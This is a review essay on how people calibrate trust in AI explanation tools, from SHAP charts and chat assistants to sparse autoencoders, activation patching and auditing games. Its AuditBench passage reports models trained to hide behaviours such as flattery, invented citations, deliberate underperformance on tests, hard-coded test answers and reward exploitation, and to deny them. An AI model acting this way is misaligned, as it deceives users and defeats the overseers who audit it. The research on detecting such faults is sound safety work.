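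Forcing functions can replace some over-reliance with under-use, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Users' dislike of forcing functions also matters, because companies choose software partly by how much their staff like it. A team comparing two tools by user ratings could easily reject the one that leads to better decisions.

The equivalent in an interpretability tool would be to ask a data scientist to sketch the age curve she expects before showing her the real one. She would probably draw a smooth rise followed by a gentle fall, so the jump at 38 would be hard to miss. But the sketch would also commit her to her own beliefs. The practitioners whom Côté and colleagues interviewed already doubted explanations that contradicted their expectations, and sketching first could make them more likely to reject a chart that is surprising but faithful.

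Asking people for a first judgment also makes reliance harder to measure. In Schemmer and colleagues' method, participants give their own answer before they see the advice, which is itself a mild forcing function. Studies that use this method may therefore underestimate how much the same people would over-rely on advice at work, where most tools show the explanation immediately.

### Dashboards and chat interfaces

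If people misread a chart because it leaves something out, one remedy is to give them a second chart. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations to reduce such misunderstandings, and warns that letting users explore freely doesn't guarantee that they will understand.

The nine interviews by Xuan and colleagues support the warning. After participants had studied three explanations separately, they saw all three on one dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Most still relied on a favourite explanation. One person had guessed the ranking of inputs from the prediction curves, noticed that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and concluded that the curves were a good way to find the ranking. Participants then used a chat assistant that answered each question by running a suitable explanation method. It gave them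 the right information, but several kept their old misreading because nobody had told them what was wrong with it. One insisted on using the prediction curves to rank the inputs even after reading about a method designed for ranking.

The researchers then built a chat assistant that tells users when a chart can't answer their question, explains why, and only then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. One group saw a chart with a brief note on what it showed. The second had a limited assistant that said what the chart couldn't show, and the third had the full version. People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without an assistant. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

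| Correct answers | Chart and note | Assistant states limits | Assistant states limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Prediction curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These improvements are large, and the assistant appears to have made people better at telling good inferences from bad ones, which calibrated trust requires. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, whereas they would have dropped if people had just learned to say "cannot tell" to everything. With the full version, people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

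People with an assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, so some of their gain may come from extra practice. The online experiment didn't include the ordinary chat assistant, so the evidence that a chat window alone doesn't help comes from nine people.

Candour about limits also had a drawback. People whose assistant only stated what the SHAP chart couldn't show rated the chart as less detailed than people without an assistant did, although both groups saw the same chart. Adding the second explanation removed this difference.

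None of these studies tested managers. The online participants may resemble many managers in having little technical training, but they weren't responsible for approving a model, and they could question the assistant directly. A manager who reads one sentence in a slide deck can ask only the person who wrote it. Xuan and colleagues also say the assistant still needs testing with experts, whose misreadings may be different.

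### Displays of uncertainty

Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools should show their imperfections more openly, including the uncertainty in the data, because the more sceptical practitioners in the 2024 experiment gave better answers. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The sceptical practitioners may have found reasons to doubt the data because they understood it better. Making others more sceptical might lower their trust in correct explanations as well as wrong ones.

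The kind of uncertainty a tool displays also matters. A band around each SHAP score could show how much the score changes when the model is retrained with a different random seed, which would warn a practitioner not to rely on a close ranking. But it would do little to expose the false jump at 38, because every retrained model would learn from the same altered ages and reproduce the jump. The band around it would probably be narrow, and a data scientist could take that as confirmation that 38-year-olds really earn more.

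## Expertise and training

A data scientist who understood such a band would not take it as proof that 38-year-olds earn more. Practitioners might gain this kind of knowledge through experience or teaching. The evidence on experience comes mostly from small samples and exploratory analyses, and there is much less evidence on teaching.

### Novices and experts with the same charts

Naqvi and colleagues compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Each participant spent a little over an hour with a notebook containing the *Titanic* passenger data, an opaque model that predicted who survived, and a set of SHAP charts. They thought aloud as they explored, answered ten multiple-choice questions, and then discussed how much they had relied on SHAP.

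The novices moved quickly from the data to the charts and treated them as ground truth. One found the plots more accurate than their own intuition. Many justified their answers only by citing a plot, and some made up stories to explain it. For example, one supposed that passengers with expensive tickets survived because they had "more boats for emergencies".

Another novice remembered a dependence plot as showing that men on the *Titanic* were more likely to survive than women, and was satisfied when an individual prediction seemed to agree. In fact women survived far more often, as a different novice correctly read from the charts. A user can therefore trust a chart completely while misreading it.

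The experts began with the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses, then used SHAP to check those hypotheses. They wanted more validation of the data before anyone trained a model. Many skimmed the charts after studying one of each kind, and in most cases they ignored SHAP and wrote their own code. One said he would rather "just plot the age distribution". Such a plot would be a good way to find a false cluster of 38-year-olds, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned from them.

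Some of the experts' distrust came from not knowing what the SHAP scores meant. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, but a SHAP score compares a prediction with the average and doesn't give a rate of change. He was right to hold back until he knew, though the answer was available and he had a tutorial in front of him.

Several experts also blamed SHAP for a problem with the model. They saw signs that the model was overfitted to a few unusual passengers, and treated this as a flaw in SHAP, although SHAP had revealed it. Only two of the 12 experts distinguished problems with the explanation from problems with the data or the model. If an expert who makes this mistake tells a manager that SHAP is unreliable here, the manager may stop using SHAP and continue to use the faulty model.

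Novices preferred simple bar charts and found denser plots cluttered or confusing. Experts found the bar charts too simple and preferred dependence plots and tables of similar passengers with different predictions, which let them draw their own conclusions. But many experts stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough, while novices kept returning to them and noticed odd cases that experts had missed.

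### Why the scores don't rank the groups

Novices got 80.9% of the ten questions right on average and experts got 74.2%. The gap of 6.7 points is two-thirds of one question. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the standard error of the gap is

√(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 points

The gap between novices and experts is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from novices being about 21 points better to experts being about 8 points better. If the true difference were 6.7 points, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

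The questions also favoured people who studied the charts closely. Many were about what a SHAP plot showed, and novices had spent 12.1% of their session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts. The researchers did not plant a fault or show anyone a wrong explanation, so treating SHAP as ground truth did the novices little harm. A test with scrambled charts might have reversed the result.

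It is also unclear how much expertise the expert group had. Their median job experience was 16.5 months, compared with 5 months for the novices, and nobody in the study was over 30. The researchers meant to separate experts from novices at a score of 67% on an AI literacy test, adjusting the result in rare cases after an interview. But seven of the 11 novices scored above 67%, and one expert scored 45%.

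The interview may well have been the better guide. But it asked people how they chose and checked their data, so the researchers may have classed some people as experts partly because they sounded careful. That would make it less surprising that the experts then behaved carefully. The researchers reduced this risk by labelling what people said and did before bringing the two categories back into the analysis.

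The researchers had good reason not to rely on the test alone. Their first appeal, on Reddit and LinkedIn, brought in 400 people with high scores, but in interviews they found that most of these people knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. They excluded all 400 and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and people they trusted. They also dropped a questionnaire asking people to rate their own AI literacy, because almost everyone gave themselves high marks.

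Other studies of practitioners often recruit online and rely on self-reported experience. If those reports are unreliable, a real effect of experience will look weaker than it is, or disappear.

### What experience changes

Both earlier studies by Kaur and colleagues measured experience by self-report, and their results at first seem to conflict with each other and with the interviews.

| Study | Measure of experience | What went with more experience |
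|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey, 197 people | Time spent using machine learning | Better reading of charts, less confidence in the model, lower deployment ratings |
| 2024 experiment, 119 people | Practice in machine learning, and hours with interpretability tools | No clear change in satisficing, slightly fewer visually tempting errors |
| 2026 sessions, 23 people | Literacy test and interview | More checking, more dismissal of SHAP, less willingness to revisit first impressions |

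In the 2020 survey, Kaur and colleagues estimated that deployment ratings fell by 0.02 points, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each extra unit of time a respondent had used machine learning. The unit appears to be a month, in which case four more years of experience would correspond to a rating about one point lower. This is a noticeable difference, but there were many exceptions. One respondent with only two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in scrambled charts.

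In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found no sign that experience made people less likely to settle for a good-enough answer. But participants who had spent more hours using interpretability tools made fewer of the errors that are easy to make when glancing at a chart, such as picking the longest bar when the answer depended on the sum of all the bars. Years of experience in machine learning were not associated with fewer of these errors. All the measures of experience together explained only about 9% of the variation in these errors.

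Some experienced people took a different shortcut and relied on what they already knew. One participant had seen similar datasets before and could guess which inputs went together. Another used common sense about income and felt able to answer without looking at the ranking of inputs. The experts on the *Titanic* task who stopped looking at charts once they had understood "enough" were probably doing the same.

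I think the three findings fit together if experience mostly makes people more doubtful in general, and only slightly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. In the survey, every respondent saw a model trained on faulty data, so more doubt looked like good judgment. SHAP was mostly useful on the *Titanic* task, so the same doubt looked like rigidity there. The 2024 questions tested whether people found the right answer, which takes more than doubt.

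General doubt can lead practitioners to reject more explanations without making them much better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Suppose a trusting practitioner accepts 90% of right explanations and 80% of wrong ones, while a cautious one accepts 60% and 50%. Both are only 10 percentage points more likely to accept a right explanation than a wrong one.

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Trusting practitioner | Cautious practitioner |
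|---|---|---|
| 70 explanations are right | 63 + 6 = 69 | 42 + 15 = 57 |
| 30 explanations are right | 27 + 14 = 41 | 18 + 35 = 53 |

The first number in each sum is how many right explanations people accepted, and the second is how many wrong ones they rejected. Caution helps when most explanations are wrong but hurts when most are right. A company that wants calibrated trust needs people who accept many more of the right explanations than the wrong ones, and none of these studies shows that experience teaches people to do this.

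This account is a guess. The studies' results could also differ because they used different tasks and different measures of experience, and the first two analyses were exploratory. To test the account, researchers would have to show novices and experts both sound and faulty explanations and count how often each group accepts faulty ones and rejects sound ones. If the account is right, experts would reject more of the faulty explanations than novices, but also more of the sound ones that are surprising.

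People also don't always use what they know. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed a model's wrong recommendation even though they could usually do the task alone, had information pointing to very low confidence in the system, and had the expertise to understand that information. The study was online and used hypothetical scenarios, so bad decisions had no real consequences, but it suggests that understanding a warning and acting on it are separate skills.

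Naqvi and colleagues propose pairing novices with experts, so that the novices' curiosity and the experts' caution check each other. They suggest each person write down an interpretation before seeing anyone else's, since an expert who dismisses SHAP early could discourage a novice from exploring it. This seems sensible, but every participant worked alone, so the study couldn't test whether pairs would make better decisions.

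### People with and without an AI background

A practitioner and a manager usually differ more in knowledge than two data scientists do. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one described its actions without reasons, and one showed the numbers that determined its choices.

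The numbers were Q-values, which are learned estimates of how useful each action is in a given situation. The robot takes the action with the highest value:

chosen action = the action a with the largest Q(s, a)

where s is the current situation. If "left" had a value of 0.3 and "right" had 0.8, the robot would go right. These numbers are a faithful account of the choice, but they don't reveal that there was a boulder on the left. Someone who sees only 0.3 and 0.8 can predict the move without learning the reason for it.

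Participants rated each robot on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable it seemed, then ranked the robots and gave their reasons. People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, for different reasons, but those with an AI background were more prone to it. Both groups also found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended.

People with technical training over-trusted numbers here, while Naqvi and colleagues' experts were very suspicious of SHAP. But those experts distrusted the tool's summary of the data. They still liked dense plots and tables that they could analyse themselves, even though they complained that they didn't know how the software had calculated them. Training may make people wary of ready-made conclusions but too comfortable with anything that looks like raw data.

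The robot study measured participants' impressions of three robots that performed equally well. Since participants had no differences in performance to detect, their ratings can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has a similar limit. It compared ten novices and ten experts using three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, but it was designed to measure the software's usability and people's satisfaction with the explanations. Either can be high even when an explanation is wrong.

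Ehsan and colleagues also describe earlier fieldwork closer to a manager's situation. Business analysts judged a model good or bad by its accuracy score, while data scientists wanted to know which types of error lay behind the score. A practitioner who reports only an accuracy figure may therefore expect further questions about the model, while her listener takes the figure as the final answer. The robot study tested people who, like many managers, had no AI background, but they had no model to approve and no practitioner to question.

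### Why the tutorials seem to have taught little

Participants in the 2020 sessions had a printed tutorial that gave a light overview of the mathematics and described each chart. Survey respondents also had access to a tutorial. The tutorials explained what the scores meant, but hardly any respondents could describe the score axis accurately. Kaur and colleagues doubt that session participants had absorbed the tutorials well enough to read the charts as intended.

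In the 2026 study, the tutorial followed SHAP's official documentation and showed an example of each chart with its interpretation. The examples used income data because the researchers didn't want participants to see the *Titanic* charts before answering questions about them. This made the test fairer, but participants had to apply what they read to a new dataset on their own.

Both tutorials resemble what a practitioner gets when she installs one of these packages. She reads how to interpret a chart before she has a question about it, and nobody checks whether she understood. Neither paper describes exercises in which people interpreted a chart and then found out whether they were right, or examples of charts that looked sensible but came from bad data. Someone could learn from such a tutorial what a dependence plot is and still not know that a jump at the average age is a classic sign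 that missing ages were filled in with the average.

All this is inferred from poor results, because everyone in these studies had a tutorial. Without a comparison group that had no tutorial, we can't tell how much the tutorials taught, only that they weren't enough. Practice may help, since novices in the 2026 sessions often misread the complex plots at first but became more accurate by the end, after an hour of explaining their thinking aloud. But they had no feedback on their answers, and the researchers didn't set out to measure learning.

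Tutorials can also feel more useful than they are. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested whether tutorials built from a model's patterns could help crowdworkers tell deceptive writing from genuine writing. Participants said the training was useful but could not understand why particular features marked a text as deceptive or genuine. In one experiment, neither guidelines nor a statement of the model's accuracy significantly raised trust in its predictions. Participants trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, as calibration requires, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the tutorials were responsible.

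### Literacy lessons and practice with feedback

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on models. Practitioners also have to judge the tool that explains the model, and a basic lesson probably has less to offer people who train models for a living. The experts on the *Titanic* task knew that models can overfit but didn't recognise overfitting in SHAP's output, which suggests that practitioners might instead need to learn how such problems appear in a tool's explanations.

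The most encouraging result on teaching comes from the chat assistant built by Xuan and colleagues. Its users were still better at recognising questions a chart couldn't answer after the assistant was taken away. However, the charts were correct, so the assistant didn't teach users to spot incorrect ones.

Practice with wrong explanations would go further. Users rarely find out at work that an explanation was wrong. In a training course, a teacher could show them charts whose faults the teacher already knows and tell them after each answer what they missed.

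*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* comes close to this design. Participants saw heatmaps meant to show which parts of a time series a simulated AI had used, and predicted whether the AI would label the series Class A or Class B. They completed 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. The feedback gave only the AI's actual label, so participants had to judge whether the heatmaps were correct by how well their own predictions turned out. Everyone received feedback during practice, so the study did not compare them with people who had none.

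Another option is to let people look for an AI system's errors themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) examines this kind of debugging as a way to promote appropriate reliance. This too concerns trust in the AI's advice, so a practitioner could become very good at finding a model's mistakes without learning when SHAP's explanations of the model are wrong.

No trial appears to have given practitioners practice on explanations known to be wrong, with feedback, and then tested them on new explanations against a control group. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Half the participants would read the usual tutorial. The other half would work through charts from sound models, from models trained on altered data, and from sound models with the input names scrambled. For each chart, they would say whether the data, the model or the explanation was at fault, and then receive feedback. Everyone would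 then take the same test on unfamiliar charts, without feedback.

The test would need plenty of sound charts, because a course full of faulty ones could teach people to suspect everything. Its graduates might catch the jump at 38 but also reject a dozen harmless bumps, which is the kind of caution the experts already had. There seems to be no such trial with managers either, and they would need a different one because they usually have to judge a practitioner's summary of the chart.

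## Tools that read the internal workings of language models

Charts of the income model have labels such as "age" and "education" because somebody named those columns before training. A language model's activations, however, are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so a person or another language model has to describe them in words before anyone can make sense of them.

Most users of these tools are researchers and auditors who specialise in language models. There is much more evidence on whether the tools work than on whether these users trust them the right amount.

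### What the researcher sees

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the activations at one layer and rebuilds them from a small number of active features:

features = φ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂ × features + b₂

Here h is the list of activations for one token (a word or piece of a word). Training fits the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and φ sets most of the features to zero. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The SAEs had about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of activations. For each token, a researcher sees a short list of active features, each with its strength and a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The SAE computes only the strengths. A second language model usually writes the label by summarising passages where the feature was active.

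Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ as little as possible. In an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher copies one activation, at layer 20 of the word "Tower", into the matching place in the Colosseum prompt and lets the model finish. It now answers "Paris". The usual score is

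effect = F(with the swap) − F(without the swap)

where F might be how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The result is a measured change in behaviour, so nobody has to guess at a label. But the researcher chose the prompts and the score, and she also supplies the interpretation. The experiment shows that this activation was enough to change this answer. To claim that the model stores the landmark's location at layer 20, she would have to test many other layers, positions and prompts.

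Lincroft and colleagues' software also includes the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, choosing a next word, to an earlier layer. At layer 20 of "Tower", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. These words come from the model's own vocabulary and indicate what information is present at that point, though later layers may overwrite it or never use it.

Li and colleagues trained language models to describe activations in words. They inserted each activation, a list of numbers, into the describing model's input as if it were a word, asked what kind of text activates it, and trained the model to answer with an existing SAE label, such as "city names". The labels came from a public catalogue and had been written by other models. A separate model, which agreed with human judges 81% of the time, then judged how closely each new description matched the label.

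On this test, the Llama model scored 76 out of 100 when it described its own features. A different model of the same size scored 70, and a much larger Llama scored 74 at best. This suggests a model has some advantage in describing its own activations. Li and colleagues also measured how well a description predicts when its feature is active, and found a correlation of 0.45 for the trained model's descriptions and 0.43 for the catalogue labels. The catalogue labels, which were used as the correct answers in training, were therefore a loose guide to the features.

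*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some of the tasks researchers use to test these tools, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original text.

### From an activation to a claim

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a safety auditor who uses SAE features to decide whether a model should answer a request that contains the word "culture", in the sense of growing a pathogen.

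| Step | What the auditor has | Who supplied the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A list of numbers for each token | Nobody |
| Feature | A few SAE features with high values | Nobody |
| Label | A phrase about cultivating a pathogen | A language model that summarised other texts with the same features active |
| Claim | "The model understands this as a request about growing a pathogen" | The auditor |

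The auditor blocks the request. Ladner and Althoff then replace a word with a synonym. The strongest features now have labels about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through, although the model and the meaning of the request are unchanged.

A label in the table may fit the texts that the labelling model summarised but not this one. The auditor may also assume that the model acts on whatever the label names, when the feature could be active simply because the text contains the word "culture".

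### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI, much like the randomization tests for saliency maps. A researcher runs her tool on copies of the network with random weights and counts how many give a result at least as good as the real one:

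p = (1 + number of random copies that do as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 12 of 100 random copies match the trained model, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. With 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, which meets that standard. The check requires no retraining for tools that analyse a finished model.

The paper used 100 randomised copies each time it applied this test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations.

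| What the probe looked for | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, most of all in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better |
| Where a named place is on the map | Pythia-160m | Much better | Final layers clearly better |

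Random networks do well because the words themselves reveal much of the answer. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers preserve that information. The first row therefore shows that a successful probe was poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, although BERT may still have learned something about it. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have been too confident. The third row shows that a real finding can pass the test.

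The same paper cites work in which SAEs found features that looked interpretable in untrained language models.

### When internal tools beat questioning the model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when looking inside a model works better for an auditor than asking the model why it did something. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each decision came with ten named facts, such as the car's colour and year, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third received no training in explanation.

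An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and predicted the model's other 90 decisions. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent received besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
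| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Questioning the model worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, helped. Both score each fact by its influence on the decision, so they are closer to the attribution methods that data scientists use than to SAEs. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which tries to map the path of a computation through the network, did not reliably help.

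Zhong and colleagues examined what explained the variation in scores in 80 of the car models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% in logit-lens scores. Almost half of the variation in logit-lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens can show strong activity for "colour" only because the prompt mentions colour, and a researcher could easily conclude from this that colour matters to the decision.

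This is a good test of the information in each tool's output, but a weaker test of how well the tools work in practice. The model had 2 billion parameters, the rules were artificially simple, and the agent couldn't choose its own questions. The agent was GPT-5.1, and a human specialist might have used the SAE features better. The researchers partly addressed this by having another AI agent spend 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 versions and found only small gains over relevance patching, none of which came from SAE features.

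### How far a replacement network matches the model

Ladner and Althoff call a sparse autoencoder an interpretable replacement network because it stands in for part of the model. They also tested transcoders, another kind of replacement network, which reproduce what one block of the model computes.

They took the 20 strongest features for a sentence, paraphrased the sentence and measured how much the two lists overlapped:

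overlap = features in both lists / features in either list

If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are averages across layers for some of the models they tested:

| Model and replacement network | One word replaced by a synonym | Sentence rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
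| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means the lists share only about five of their 20 features. The researchers could test only some paraphrases, and others might do worse.

The list of features may change because the model itself processes the paraphrase differently, rather than because the replacement network is at fault. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, so the new features could accurately describe a model that is sensitive to small changes in wording.

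To separate the two problems, Ladner and Althoff measured the gap between the replacement and the model directly. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model if

|model's value − replacement's value| ≤ δ

for every number in the layer and every point in a region that covers the paraphrases. Software for proving properties of neural networks gives a value of δ that the gap certainly never exceeds, and a search for bad cases gives a value that it certainly reaches. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the proven limit was below 1, about the size of the changes that paraphrases cause in the model itself. The gap widened in later layers, to a point where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still allow a meaningful interpretation.

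Training the SAE with this gap in mind cut the proven limit by about 90% at layer 6 of GPT-2. It also left fewer active features, which makes the output easier to read. But the proof guaranteed that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every paraphrase. Although the improved SAE is closer to the model, an auditor still shouldn't expect its labels to hold when someone rewords the request.

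These proofs cover one layer at a time in small models, because the software can't yet handle a whole language model.

### Causal claims and their assumptions

A patching experiment can give a perfect score to a wrong account of a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small example in which a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal parts, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either part is 1.

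Suppose a researcher proposes that the network works through A alone. She switches B off, and the output is still right every time. A colleague who proposes B alone gets the same perfect result by switching A off. Both explanations are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. They can test both by giving the network an input of 0 and forcing A to 1. The output becomes 1, which contradicts the colleague's explanation, and forcing B to 1 instead contradicts the researcher's in the same way. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which test will distinguish between rival explanations.

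In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers admit to this problem by checking whether ten well-known papers stated the conditions under which their causal claims would follow from their results. For activation patching, one such condition is that the swap doesn't switch on a parallel route. For SAEs, one is that the features are the model's real building blocks rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

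None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. None included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, though three made partial attempts. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The two that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

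Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is. Two people also coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally reveal one. They agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed. The missing sections also reflect custom, since Lin and Liu borrow the standard from econometrics, and a paper can be right without meeting it.

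Their better evidence is that unstated assumptions have turned out to be false. They cite a comparison of two SAEs of different sizes for the same model, in which about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the size of SAE she chose. Earlier SAE papers had attributed behaviour to individual features without warning readers of this.

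### What is known about the users

Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from studies of other methods, mainly attribution. They built PatchLens to let people without a technical background use the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser. They compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built, by randomly assigning 32 non-experts to PatchLens and 29 to the guide.

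| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on how language models produce text | 7.44 of 13 | 8.66 of 13 |
| Own rating of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The quiz result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from PatchLens users scoring 2.78 questions lower to 0.34 higher, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. PatchLens users scored lower but rated their understanding slightly higher, which would be worrying if the pattern were real, but it could also be due to chance. Neither group took the quiz beforehand, so the study doesn't show how much anyone learned. It also didn't test whether people believed a misleading result, as a study of over-reliance would need to.

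In an earlier workshop by the same researchers, thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on questions of their own. When the researchers asked what they thought of such techniques, several had no opinion or said that their trust came from talking to the workshop's organisers, not from the tool's output. The data scientists who trusted SHAP because it was popular similarly relied on other people's judgment. Some of the students who were most confident at the start became less confident, and one wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers interpreted this as better calibration because the same students were making competent observations, but they had no measure of how much confidence was warranted.

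Neither group resembles the specialists who normally use these tools.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden fault into a model and ask teams to find it. This applies the planted-fault method from the SHAP experiments to specialists. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it. In the other, teams that could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

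Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but that result doesn't show which tools helped them succeed or how confident each team was before it learned the answer. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because players who know the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. They produced 56 models by combining each behaviour with two ways of teaching it and two ways of training against confession. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any were right.

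With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper model that wrote varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's activations did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs helped in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, up from 1, but in 14 or 15 with several other tools.

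The investigator failed in ways that resemble the data scientists' errors. It under-used some tools, and never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. It over-relied on another tool, which shifts a model's activations in a direction linked to honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, the investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. It also missed the significance of evidence it saw. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE labels referred to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles and didn't find the cheating.

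These results provide little evidence about calibration, even for AI investigators. Every model had a planted behaviour, so nobody measured how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that had none. The investigator could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas an auditor whose findings inform a decision to release a model has to say which conclusion she believes and how strongly.

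### Do shared review and causal tests keep specialists calibrated?

Specialists have an advantage over most people who look at a SHAP chart, because their work includes changing the model's internals and observing the effects. They also criticise one another in public. Specialists discovered the results on untrained networks and the missing SAE features, and a survey by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

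This kind of correction can take years. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached opposite conclusions about how a network performed the same task. In 2025, a third paper showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Until then, anyone who relied on either paper had no easy way to know this.

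Reviewers may also miss errors if they read only the write-up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the project's code. Code often failed to run, both in research by AI agents and in at least one project by human researchers. The system's verdicts agreed much less with those of human experts when it could read the documents but not run the code.

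The opposing view is that all readers, including specialists, over-rely on fluent labels just as they do on charts. In the closest evidence, an experiment by Xuan and colleagues on ordinary explanations of simple models, people over-interpreted the explanations they understood best. SAE labels are very easy to understand. They also show less than the bars on a SHAP chart, because a model wrote them and readers can't tell from the wording how well a label fits the feature. But the participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for specialists, who know where labels come from.

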